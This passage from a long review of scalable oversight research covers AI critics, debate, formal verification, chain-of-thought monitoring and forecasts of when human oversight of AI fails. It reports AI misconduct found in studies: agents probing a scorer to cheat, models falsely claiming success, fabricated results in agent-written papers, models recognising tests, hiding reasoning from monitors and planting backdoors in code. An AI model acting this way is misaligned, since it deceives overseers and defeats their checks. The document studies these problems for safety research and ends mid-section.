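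The labellers might have been accepting bad criticisms. To check this, other labellers wrote misleading summaries, each with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with AI help and 27% of the time without it. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, about the same as the 73% for unassisted labellers.

The assistance helped, but labellers who had it still missed more than half of the planted flaws. They could also read the passages, and were told to read only as much as they needed. Many could probably have found the flaws without help by reading more carefully. The experiment therefore shows that a critic makes people more thorough, but it is weaker evidence that a critic lets them judge work beyond their ability.

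*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critics can also invent problems in the work they criticise. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which looks for bugs in code, outperformed individual people, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that people working with CriticGPT did no better than it did alone.

### When help removes useful disagreement

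A much larger experiment suggests that assistance can make people worse at the most important part of the job. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including possible lies by a model, potentially unsafe plans by AI agents, and factual questions. At least three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

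Without help, people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 78% of the time.

In one form of assistance, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short argument for each. In another, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and answered those it was confident about. People answered the rest and corrected any of Gemini's answers they disagreed with.

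| | Three possible answers (Sonnet) | Question in parts (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

The overall scores barely moved, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. In one dataset about lying, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Choosing at random would have been right at least a third of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so the wrong answer or the argument for it must have been more convincing.

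Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. But the drop is large and similar for both methods, and it fits the earlier finding that people with AI explanations missed more errors.

### Debate with human judges

Most debate experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that the researchers assign. That answer is usually wrong half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier results. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

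Carro and colleagues then ran experiments without hidden information, with 507 people in total. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life). In the basic version, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

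Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but it looks more impressive than it is because accuracy started below chance. The researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false general belief about the topic. If reading the debate had only made people unsure enough to guess at random, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%, accounting for more than half of the gain. The final scores for debate and consultancy are also too close to show a clear difference with fewer than 100 people in each group.

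Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

The experiment didn't test simply asking the model for its own answer. But some AI judges answered the same questions before seeing a debate, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were each right about 85% of the time. The facts had probably appeared in the models' training data. Both models are less capable than the debaters, yet a person would have done far better by copying either one's answers than by judging the debate. Debate then raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90% and seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

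A debater's style can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as technical jargon, extra length or fallacious reasoning. These styles moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

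Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an arbitrary change of style would probably matter less. But training would select for effective styles in much the same way. The effects might cancel out if both debaters learned the same tricks, but only one side used them in this experiment.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out four claims that developers who train an AI through debate would have to defend: the AI has become good at debating, being good at debating means it is mostly honest, it stays honest once in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The second claim is harder to defend if judges reward style. The first training experiments, which used AI judges, had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues' review, in one experiment training through debate reduced reward hacking,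 in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers want. In another, the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

### Has any method beaten the model's own answer?

In *Confirmation bias*, the paper on people researching GPT-4's answers, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten "open consultancy" with a frontier model. In open consultancy, the model argues for its own answer, and a person reads the argument before deciding. It is harder to beat than ordinary consultancy because a capable model is usually right.

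The debate experiments of 2026 don't change this, because the researchers assigned each debater's position. Shi and colleagues did compare people's judgements with the model's own answers. They tried to predict when to trust people over the model, but across 260 set-ups, even the best rule in each was on average 0.3 points worse than always using whichever was more accurate, the people or the model.

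The closest to an exception is work by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who built an AI fact-checker that searches the web and tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. It classified 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But people were more accurate on sentences where the fact-checker's verdicts varied across repeated attempts. Jain and colleagues therefore sent people only the 280 sentences on which it was least confident.

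This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people saw the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found but not its reasoning or verdict. Showing those as well led people to accept more of the fact-checker's errors, and showing two opposing arguments didn't help.

People and AI together therefore beat the AI alone, which is an important result. It doesn't quite answer Recchia and colleagues' challenge, since the AI was a purpose-built fact-checker and people saw only 15% of the sentences. The method also depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is wrong. The published figures imply that more than half of the fact-checker's errors were in the high-confidence sentences, which nobody reviewed. People could also do this task themselves by searching the web, so the experiment doesn't show that evidence helps with work beyond their ability.

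In a later round, the same pool of people had become better at fact-checking, and seeing the evidence no longer clearly improved their accuracy. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no help.

### Training models to write work that is easier to check

Another approach changes the work rather than the checker. In a prover-verifier game, a capable model (the prover) writes solutions, and a weaker model (the verifier) judges them. Ideally, the game is complete, meaning a suitable prover can always convince the verifier of a correct answer, and sound, meaning no prover can convince it of a wrong one. In the earlier notation, a perfect verifier accepts all correct work (*t* = 100%) and no wrong work (*f* = 0), whichever prover produced it.

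*FindTheFlaws* describes how Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used such a game to train models on school mathematics. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions and a "sneaky" prover for wrong ones, while the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. This differs from ordinary training for approval because the sneaky prover keeps finding wrong solutions that look right, and the verifier learns to stop approving them.

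*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites Kirchner and colleagues' finding that the training also made the solutions easier to check for human raters with little time. But the solutions were right slightly less often than those of a model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The rewriting didn't reduce accuracy, but the paper leaves tests with people to future work.

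School mathematics problems have known answers, so developers can train the verifier to recognize wrong solutions. On tasks that nobody can grade, they would have to hope that a verifier trained on easier problems still worked, and that people could also check the solutions a small model can check.

### Moving the human task from the proof to the specification

With AI critics and debaters, a person still has to judge the final argument. Lean checks mathematical proofs mechanically, so people only have to check that the formal statement is the one they care about. AI is now making the same division of work practical for ordinary software.

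*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found. Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

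These proofs establish that certain failures can't happen, which a human reviewer could hardly confirm by reading the code. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

A person now has to check the conditions in that statement. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once. A program that gave a wrong answer without a memory error would also satisfy the statement. Someone who knows how people will use the library can judge whether these gaps matter, even if they can't follow any of the proof.

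Finding properties that people can state exactly is the harder problem. People can define exactly what it means for a program never to crash with a memory error, but nobody knows how to write a formal specification for a fair legal settlement or a sensible economic policy.

### Reading how the model reached its answer

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This can help a person or a monitoring program catch problems that the answer alone doesn't reveal. For example, if a model's program passes every test, the chain of thought may show that the model wrote the program to recognise the tests rather than solve the task. An overseer can understand this reasoning even if they couldn't have judged the program itself.

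This works only if the reasoning is informative and somebody interprets it correctly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold, including that the monitor catches the harm. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time. Even a full record can be too long to read carefully. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people missed an invented ticket price in an agent's log.

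People outside the AI companies often can't see a model's reasoning in full. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only summaries of the reasoning. As of May 2026, some of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out by default.

The reasoning may also become less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible causes. Developers might penalise reasoning that a monitor flags, or accidentally let the reasoning affect the model's grades, and either could teach the model to write reasoning that looks acceptable. Training that rewards only the final answer can still change the reasoning, because the same model writes both. Future models might also do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it out.

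Earlier in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts for a report on how oversight might degrade, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* The institute's December article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. It adds that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

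A model needs to write down its reasoning only when it can't solve a problem without doing so. As models improve, they can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, researchers at OpenAI (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If that link continues, more capable models will need less written reasoning, though careful choices in later training may help keep what they do write honest.

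## Can people check AI-written alignment research?

The methods that might extend human oversight come from alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Several plans would have AI systems do much of this research while people judge the results. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team hoped to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, all within four years.

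Mistakes in this research could be unusually harmful. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a chain in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. If people approve a flawed safety argument, an unsafe system may then help to assess its own successor. Scientists in other fields can usually correct their mistakes, as physicists did when experiments undermined the belief that light travels through an invisible "ether", but a company that wrongly concludes that a very powerful AI is safe may be unable to correct its mistake.

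### The minimal viable product argument

Leike had argued for such a plan in March 2022, in *Alignment MVP*. MVP stands for "minimal viable product", the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. He argued that even if people can't find a complete solution to alignment by themselves, they could aim for an AI that speeds up alignment research enough to align more capable systems.

This AI wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It also wouldn't have to be fully aligned, because it could do useful research without access to the open internet and without revealing everything it knew. Leike thought a shortage of researchers was holding the field back, so automating their work would let organisations use computing power to make progress.

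The plan also depends on people recognising good research. Leike found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to think of one, and he wondered how good the best of a million ideas from a future model might be. He added that if people can't evaluate alignment proposals even with AI help, they will also struggle to adopt good proposals from human researchers.

Choosing from a million ideas requires a very low false acceptance rate. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ideas and 1% of the bad ones. They accept 900 good ideas and 9,990 bad ones, so only 8% of the accepted ideas are good. For 90% of the accepted ideas to be good, reviewers could accept no more than about one in 10,000 of the bad ideas. Rejecting good ideas matters much less, as Leike noted in the comments, because more computing power can generate others.

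Leike acknowledged that a system built for alignment research might speed up AI progress in general even more. But he expected AI research to become automated anyway.

### The exchange beneath the post

In the LessWrong comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth objected that a search for proposals that impress reviewers will also find proposals that fool them. Christiano replied that the size of this problem depends on the field. He said good work is much easier to recognise than to produce in mathematics, physics and computer science, but less so in fields that rest on complicated judgements. He placed alignment somewhere in between and said its branches differ widely.

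To explain those differences, Wentworth argued that work is easy to evaluate where researchers have precise definitions of what they are studying, and that alignment researchers don't yet have them. Christiano answered that good definitions are also easier to recognise than to invent.

Another commenter illustrated Wentworth's worry with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look like promising proposals to a reviewer, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work, a promising one picked at random would almost certainly fail. Christiano pointed out that the same calculation would rule out success by human researchers. Wentworth replied that human authors can examine their own reasoning as they write, so they don't have to rely only on how the finished proposal looks.

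This weakens Leike's claim that human proposals would face the same obstacle. A colleague's proposal may contain honest mistakes, but no training process has selected it for persuasiveness. One commenter also feared that people would adopt proposals too easily, because they often accept informal arguments with hidden flaws. His example was AES, a widely used encryption standard. He guessed that cryptographers had put about ten times as much effort into learning to recognise good encryption as into designing AES, and they still can't prove that AES is secure.

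Christiano concluded that people's skill at evaluating alignment claims "absolutely determines" whether delegating the research is easier than doing it themselves. Wentworth didn't consider the reviewer's intelligence a key factor, and agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement. Judging by the earlier formula for errors in accepted work, each is partly right. Skilled reviewers accept fewer bad proposals, but the share of accepted proposals that work also depends on how many good ones the AI produces. If good proposals were as rare as in the invented example, no realistic reviewer could make up for it. But that example relied on choosing documents at random, which nobody would do, and a model that had learned from good research should produce good proposals far more often.

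Christiano thought that fooling people was easier than doing good work if the review was short, but that good work quickly became the easier option if the review was long and included well-informed critics. Leike doubted that people could reliably reject bad proposals on their own, but was more optimistic about people with AI assistance.

### Scores, experiments and arguments

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides alignment research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" tasks, researchers try to improve a score, such as how rarely a model lies on a test. In empirical research, as in ordinary science, researchers run experiments, interpret the results and test the predictions that follow. Conceptual research includes strategies, descriptions of possible threats, and arguments that a system is safe, when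 nobody can yet check them by experiment or formal proof.

Experiments are harder to check than scores, and arguments are harder still, because fewer observations could show that the researcher is wrong. A score can fall and a prediction can fail, but people can evaluate a purely conceptual argument only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of doing this in philosophy, politics and predictions about the future. Research can become easier to check over time. For example, he classes the original proposal for AI debate as conceptual, but researchers have since tested debate in experiments.

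In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked Claude agents to find ways of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The task imitates people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Each method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained with perfect labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% with perfect labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

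A human checker can confirm such a score by running the method on data the agents never had access to. This matters because the agents found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and used the change in the score to work out the correct label. The score also can't show where else a method will work. The best method carried over to new mathematics and programming data, but another successful method brought no clear improvement when tested with Anthropic's production training system.

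Suppose an AI agent runs an experiment to test whether a new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues its own goal, and finds no sign of this in 1,000 scenarios. A checker can rerun the code, read the transcripts and add new scenarios. If they find no problems, they can be 95% confident that the model would show signs of scheming in fewer than about 0.3% of similar scenarios.

Checkers can't conclude that a model will behave the same way in real use as it did in a test, because it may have recognised the test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that gives a file the name "scheming_test.py", which the model under test can see. A checker who notices can rename the file and repeat the experiment. But a model might recognise a test from subtler clues that no human reviewer would think to look for.

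Suppose an agent combines ten papers into an overall assessment of whether a model is safe. A checker can confirm that each paper supports the claim that cites it, but judging how much weight the papers deserve together is much harder.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper is certain to give a reassuring result if the model is not scheming, and has a 50% chance of giving one if it is. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results lower the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a mistaken assumption that would make their results reassuring whether or not the model is scheming, the chance of scheming is about 9%. The checker has to estimate that 10% by judgement, even if every paper reported its results accurately.

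### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith also distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines the process that produced it. A physicist can judge a textbook on string theory by reading it. Someone who can't follow the physics can still consider who wrote the book and how other experts reviewed it.

People usually judge research both by checking the work and by considering whether they can trust whoever produced it. When they review a colleague's research, they often have good reason to believe that the colleague tried to get it right. With an AI, they need other evidence, such as its behavior across many tests or what researchers find when they examine its internal workings. If people repeat 200 of an agent's experiments and find that it reported all of them accurately, they have some reason to trust its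 next report.

That trust is weaker if the next task is very different, especially if it is conceptual and the 200 experiments were not. It could also be misplaced if the model behaves well only when it expects someone to check. Process-focused evaluation therefore helps most when people have good evidence that the model isn't scheming.

### Four reasons to expect hidden errors

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' errors to be harder to find than human researchers' errors, even assuming the AIs aren't scheming. They give several reasons, four of them in the paper's summary.

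**Optimisation pressure.** Training for human approval removes errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents often misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that 26% to 82% of agent-written papers, depending on the agent, contained fabricated results, including numbers that didn't match the experiment logs. Researchers caught all of these errors, so they don't show that training makes errors hard to find. The disputed experiment on training for approval, described earlier, is more direct evidence of that.

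**Reviewers may not look for errors that people rarely make.** The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that the detection company GPTZero examined 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations across 51 of them. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, so these reviewers seem to have missed the errors because they didn't look. Software can now check every citation, but only because people know about this type of error.

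Arguments people can't evaluate are more a prediction than a description of current alignment research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues could still understand their agents' ideas, and verifying them took far less time than coming up with them would have. But they expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear eventually if training rewards only results. The proof assistant Lean couldn't check most claims about whether an AI is safe, because those claims, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, have no exact formal statement.

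**Correlated faults.** AI researchers and AI reviewers may share training data, methods and blind spots. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges that made the same errors so often that it was worth only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ between their errors, then *n* judges are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two if ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation even 1,000 judges would be worth only about 2.3.

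The overlap is sometimes smaller. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The other seven were all cases where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so it isn't clear how much work the combined reviews would create for a human editor. Still, the evidence for shared faults is stronger than the evidence for the Institute's other three reasons, and using different models seems to reduce the problem without removing it.

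### How well people review AI-written papers

Human peer review is already an imperfect standard. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites controlled trials in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and training the reviewers helped little.

A November 2026 experiment suggests that an AI-written paper with a long computer record behind it can be even harder to check. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations, then planted errors that misrepresented the agent's code or logs. Eight reviewers had one hour each. Four received the paper and the code, and four also received the full research record and an AI "audit agent" that could search it and answer questions.

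| | Paper and code | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

With only the paper and code, four people found one planted error between them. The difference between the groups is striking, but the groups were tiny and everyone reviewed the same paper. Some of the reports that matched no planted error may have identified real problems. The planted errors also conflicted with records that an audit agent could search, so the result may not apply to flaws such as a poor experimental design or a weak argument. Experimental alignment papers contain similar claims about code and results, but the paper reviewed here wasn't alignment research.

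Access to the research record seems to help auditors find errors a great deal. In another test, Queen and colleagues corrupted half of the 50 claims in a report and asked an AI auditor to find them. The auditor scored 0.97 with the record and 0.27 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) similarly found that auditors detected flaws at close to chance from the paper alone, and did much better with logs and code. Yet *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

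Planted errors may make AI assistance look better than it is. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which no model found more than 21% of 91 real errors, which the papers' own authors had confirmed. Models have improved since, so the comparison with Litvak's 71 out of 100 is only suggestive. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of published papers. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than the human reviewers, but their points were less often correct, so a person using such a reviewer still has to decide which criticisms to believe.

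### Using automated research to improve checking

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic because much of the work needed to improve evaluation is empirical. Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on debate, on AI critics, and on how a model's behaviour changes between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. They could also develop better tools for examining a model's internals. People could judge much of this research by its results, then use the improved methods to evaluate conceptual work that they can't yet evaluate well.

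There are signs that the first step is practical. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents looked for ways to train models out of known faults such as deception and flattery. Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. However, the agents succeeded on work that could be scored against benchmarks chosen in advance. Anthropic's own account of the work, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, calls measuring the success of alignment research in general "enormously challenging".

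Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments to test this checking directly. In one, a team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. In another, non-experts work with agents on research problems that others have already solved, using models trained before the solutions came out. Both experiments have a known ground truth, so researchers could measure how often people accept bad alignment research and which forms of help reduce that rate.

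This should work well for misreported results and faulty code, which researchers can plant and count. It is less clearly suited to errors of judgement, such as giving ten related papers too much weight, because experts may not agree on the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate and similar methods break a hard question into easier parts, but that there is not yet a good way to recombine the answers when their uncertainties are related. Even if a method passed every test on solved problems, people would therefore still have to judge whether an unsolved problem was similar enough for those results to apply.

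## Can the measured gap predict when unaided oversight will fail?

A forecast of when unaided oversight will fail depends on a similar judgement, because it applies results about today's AI to a more capable successor. The forecast also needs a definition of failure that researchers can measure.

### What counts as failure

People gradually get worse at checking as tasks get harder, so oversight won't stop working on a particular day. A workable definition is that unaided oversight of one kind of task has failed when people's catch rate, the share of errors they catch in the time they have, falls below a stated threshold. The catch rate is one minus the false acceptance rate. The definition also needs a limit on how much correct work people may reject.

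The required catch rate depends on the stakes. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 changes a year to a hospital's software, and one in 1,000 would endanger patients. Overseers who catch 90% of those ten let about one through each year. If the hospital can tolerate only one per decade, overseers have to catch 99%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight that people achieve. An oversight gap can open simply because the stakes have risen, unlike the gap between what people can check and what they can produce.

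To account for false alarms, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* uses a standard measure from psychology called d′:

$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is 1.28 and *z*(5%) is −1.64. Overseers who catch 50% of errors and reject 5% of correct work have a d′ of 1.64. If they became more suspicious, they might catch 79% of errors and reject 20% of correct work, but their d′ would still be 1.64 because they would be no better at telling correct work from incorrect work.

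Catching 90% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate requires a d′ of 2.93. In *EduPanel*, experts reviewing an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors with a 10% false-alarm rate, so their d′ was only about 1.1.

### Ratings for the overseer and the overseen

The most developed attempt to predict oversight's success from AI ability comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between two AI models, in which one model tries to get past the other. Fourteen models played both roles, and each received two Elo ratings, like those of chess players, one for its skill as an overseer and one for its skill at getting past overseers. If the overseer's rating is *E_G* and its opponent's is *E_H*, the overseer's chance of success is

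$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

The overseer succeeds half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when its opponent is 200 points ahead, and 9% when its opponent is 400 ahead.

Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to general ability. They proposed that as general ability increases, skill at a game stays flat until a player is capable enough to play it at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when the player can't improve any further. For example, a toddler who becomes slightly more capable still loses every game of chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. The slope between the two plateaus is the number of rating points a player gains in the game for each extra point of general ability.

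One test of the idea used a simple counting game. Players take turns removing between one and four counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last one wins. The first player can always win by taking one counter and then leaving a multiple of five after every turn. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the predicted shape, levelling off once the models had found the best strategy.

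### Four games with different slopes

Engels and colleagues then used four games that more closely resemble oversight. For general ability, they used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena.

| Game | The overseer's job | As general ability rose |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | Both sides improved, overseers faster |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters did not |
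| Backdoor Code | Detect a fault hidden in a program | Both sides improved, those hiding faults faster |
| Wargames | Contain a fictional AI in a simulated crisis | Overseers improved, the fictional AI hardly did |

Three of the four games therefore favoured overseers as both sides became more capable. The debate result held on three sets of questions, but on another, neither side's rating changed much.

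The slope for Backdoor Code, which looks the most worrying game for overseers, mostly reflects models' skill at producing faults rather than at hiding them. A model won only if its program had a working fault and the overseer missed it. More capable models produced working faults more often, but overseers were no more likely to miss them. If the ratings had counted only games with a working fault, the slope might have been close to zero. The faults were also simpler than those in real attacks, and Engels and colleagues note that people would often have found them obvious.

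### Chains of AI overseers

An overseer might cope with a much stronger AI by working up to it in steps. A trusted model first oversees one that is slightly stronger. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step to get the overall chance.

Whether extra steps help depends on the game. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point lead in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and the slope is 1 for both sides. If the final AI is 400 points ahead in general ability, the lead disappears and a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate overseer, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. Adding a third step reduces this to 56%. If overseers had no lead, a single step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps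 6%.

For each of the four games, Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps when the final AI was 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability. With that number of steps, the chain succeeded 9.4% of the time in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In an online summary of an earlier version, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they wrote that success fell quickly towards zero at a difference of about 1,000 points.

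These figures are extrapolations. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so no game involved a 400-point difference. The calculation also assumes that the ratings never level off and that the steps are independent.

Real overseers may share faults. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared AI judges on the RewardBench benchmark and found that leading models were more accurate than open ones but shared more of their errors. The average correlation between the errors of leading judges from different companies was 0.42. If an overseer shares blind spots with the AI it checks, each step will be less likely to succeed. But correlation between steps doesn't necessarily make a chain less reliable than the multiplication implies, because steps that tend to succeed together are more likely to all succeed.

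Even a high success rate may be too low if oversight has to work repeatedly and a single failure would be permanent. If *p* is the chance of failure in each round, the chance of no failure in *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of failure each month, a failure is more likely than not within six years.

### What happens if the overseer is a person

In the games, many of the overseers' ratings rose with general ability. An unaided person gets no such benefit from AI progress, so the simplest way to adapt the model is to keep the person's rating fixed while the AI's rises. If people catch a share *c* of the errors, their lead in rating points is

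$$400 \log_{10}\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

People who catch 90% of the AI's errors have a 382-point lead over it, and people who catch 50% have no lead. Their catch rate therefore falls from 90% to 50% when the AI gains 382 points in this game. The slope is how many points harder the AI's errors become to catch for each point of general ability it gains.

Suppose people catch 90% of errors today and the AI's general ability rises by 100 points a year. Both figures are hypothetical, as are the slopes in the table.

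| Slope | Years until people catch 80% | Years until people catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Never |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

The date when unaided oversight will fail depends heavily on the slope, which nobody has measured for people. It also depends on the definition of failure. With a slope of 1, an organisation that needs an 80% catch rate has less than half as long before oversight fails as one that can accept 50%.

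The forecast uses people's ability to check but not their ability to produce. The gap between the two adds a rough estimate of how long people can still supervise an AI once it has overtaken them at producing. In the earlier example based on METR's method, people could check tasks four times as long as those they could do. If the length of tasks that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, AI would cross that gap in about seven months. The fourfold gap was invented, but when progress is this fast, AI may cross even a wide gap quickly.

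Researchers could measure the slope now by using old models for the test proposed earlier, in which the same people check several generations of models. Suppose people catch 90% of 300 errors by one model and 84% of 300 errors by another that is 100 points more capable. The best estimate of the slope is then 0.94, and people would catch only 50% of errors about three years after the second model. But chance variation alone would leave the slope anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.8, so the drop to 50% could take less than two years or more than 30. If the models were 400 points apart, the margin of error on the slope would shrink to about ±0.2.

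Old models would also allow a fairer test of the forecasting method. Researchers could fit the slope to models released up to 2024, predict how many of the 2026 models' errors people would catch, and then check the prediction.

Even a well-measured slope could miss sudden changes caused by training. In the programming part of Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment, evaluators caught about 70% of errors before the model was trained to win approval and 52% afterwards. That drop equals 136 rating points, more than a year of progress in the table's example with a slope of 1. The model had barely improved at programming, so a forecast based on its general ability would have predicted almost no change.

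### Whether a person's rating stays fixed

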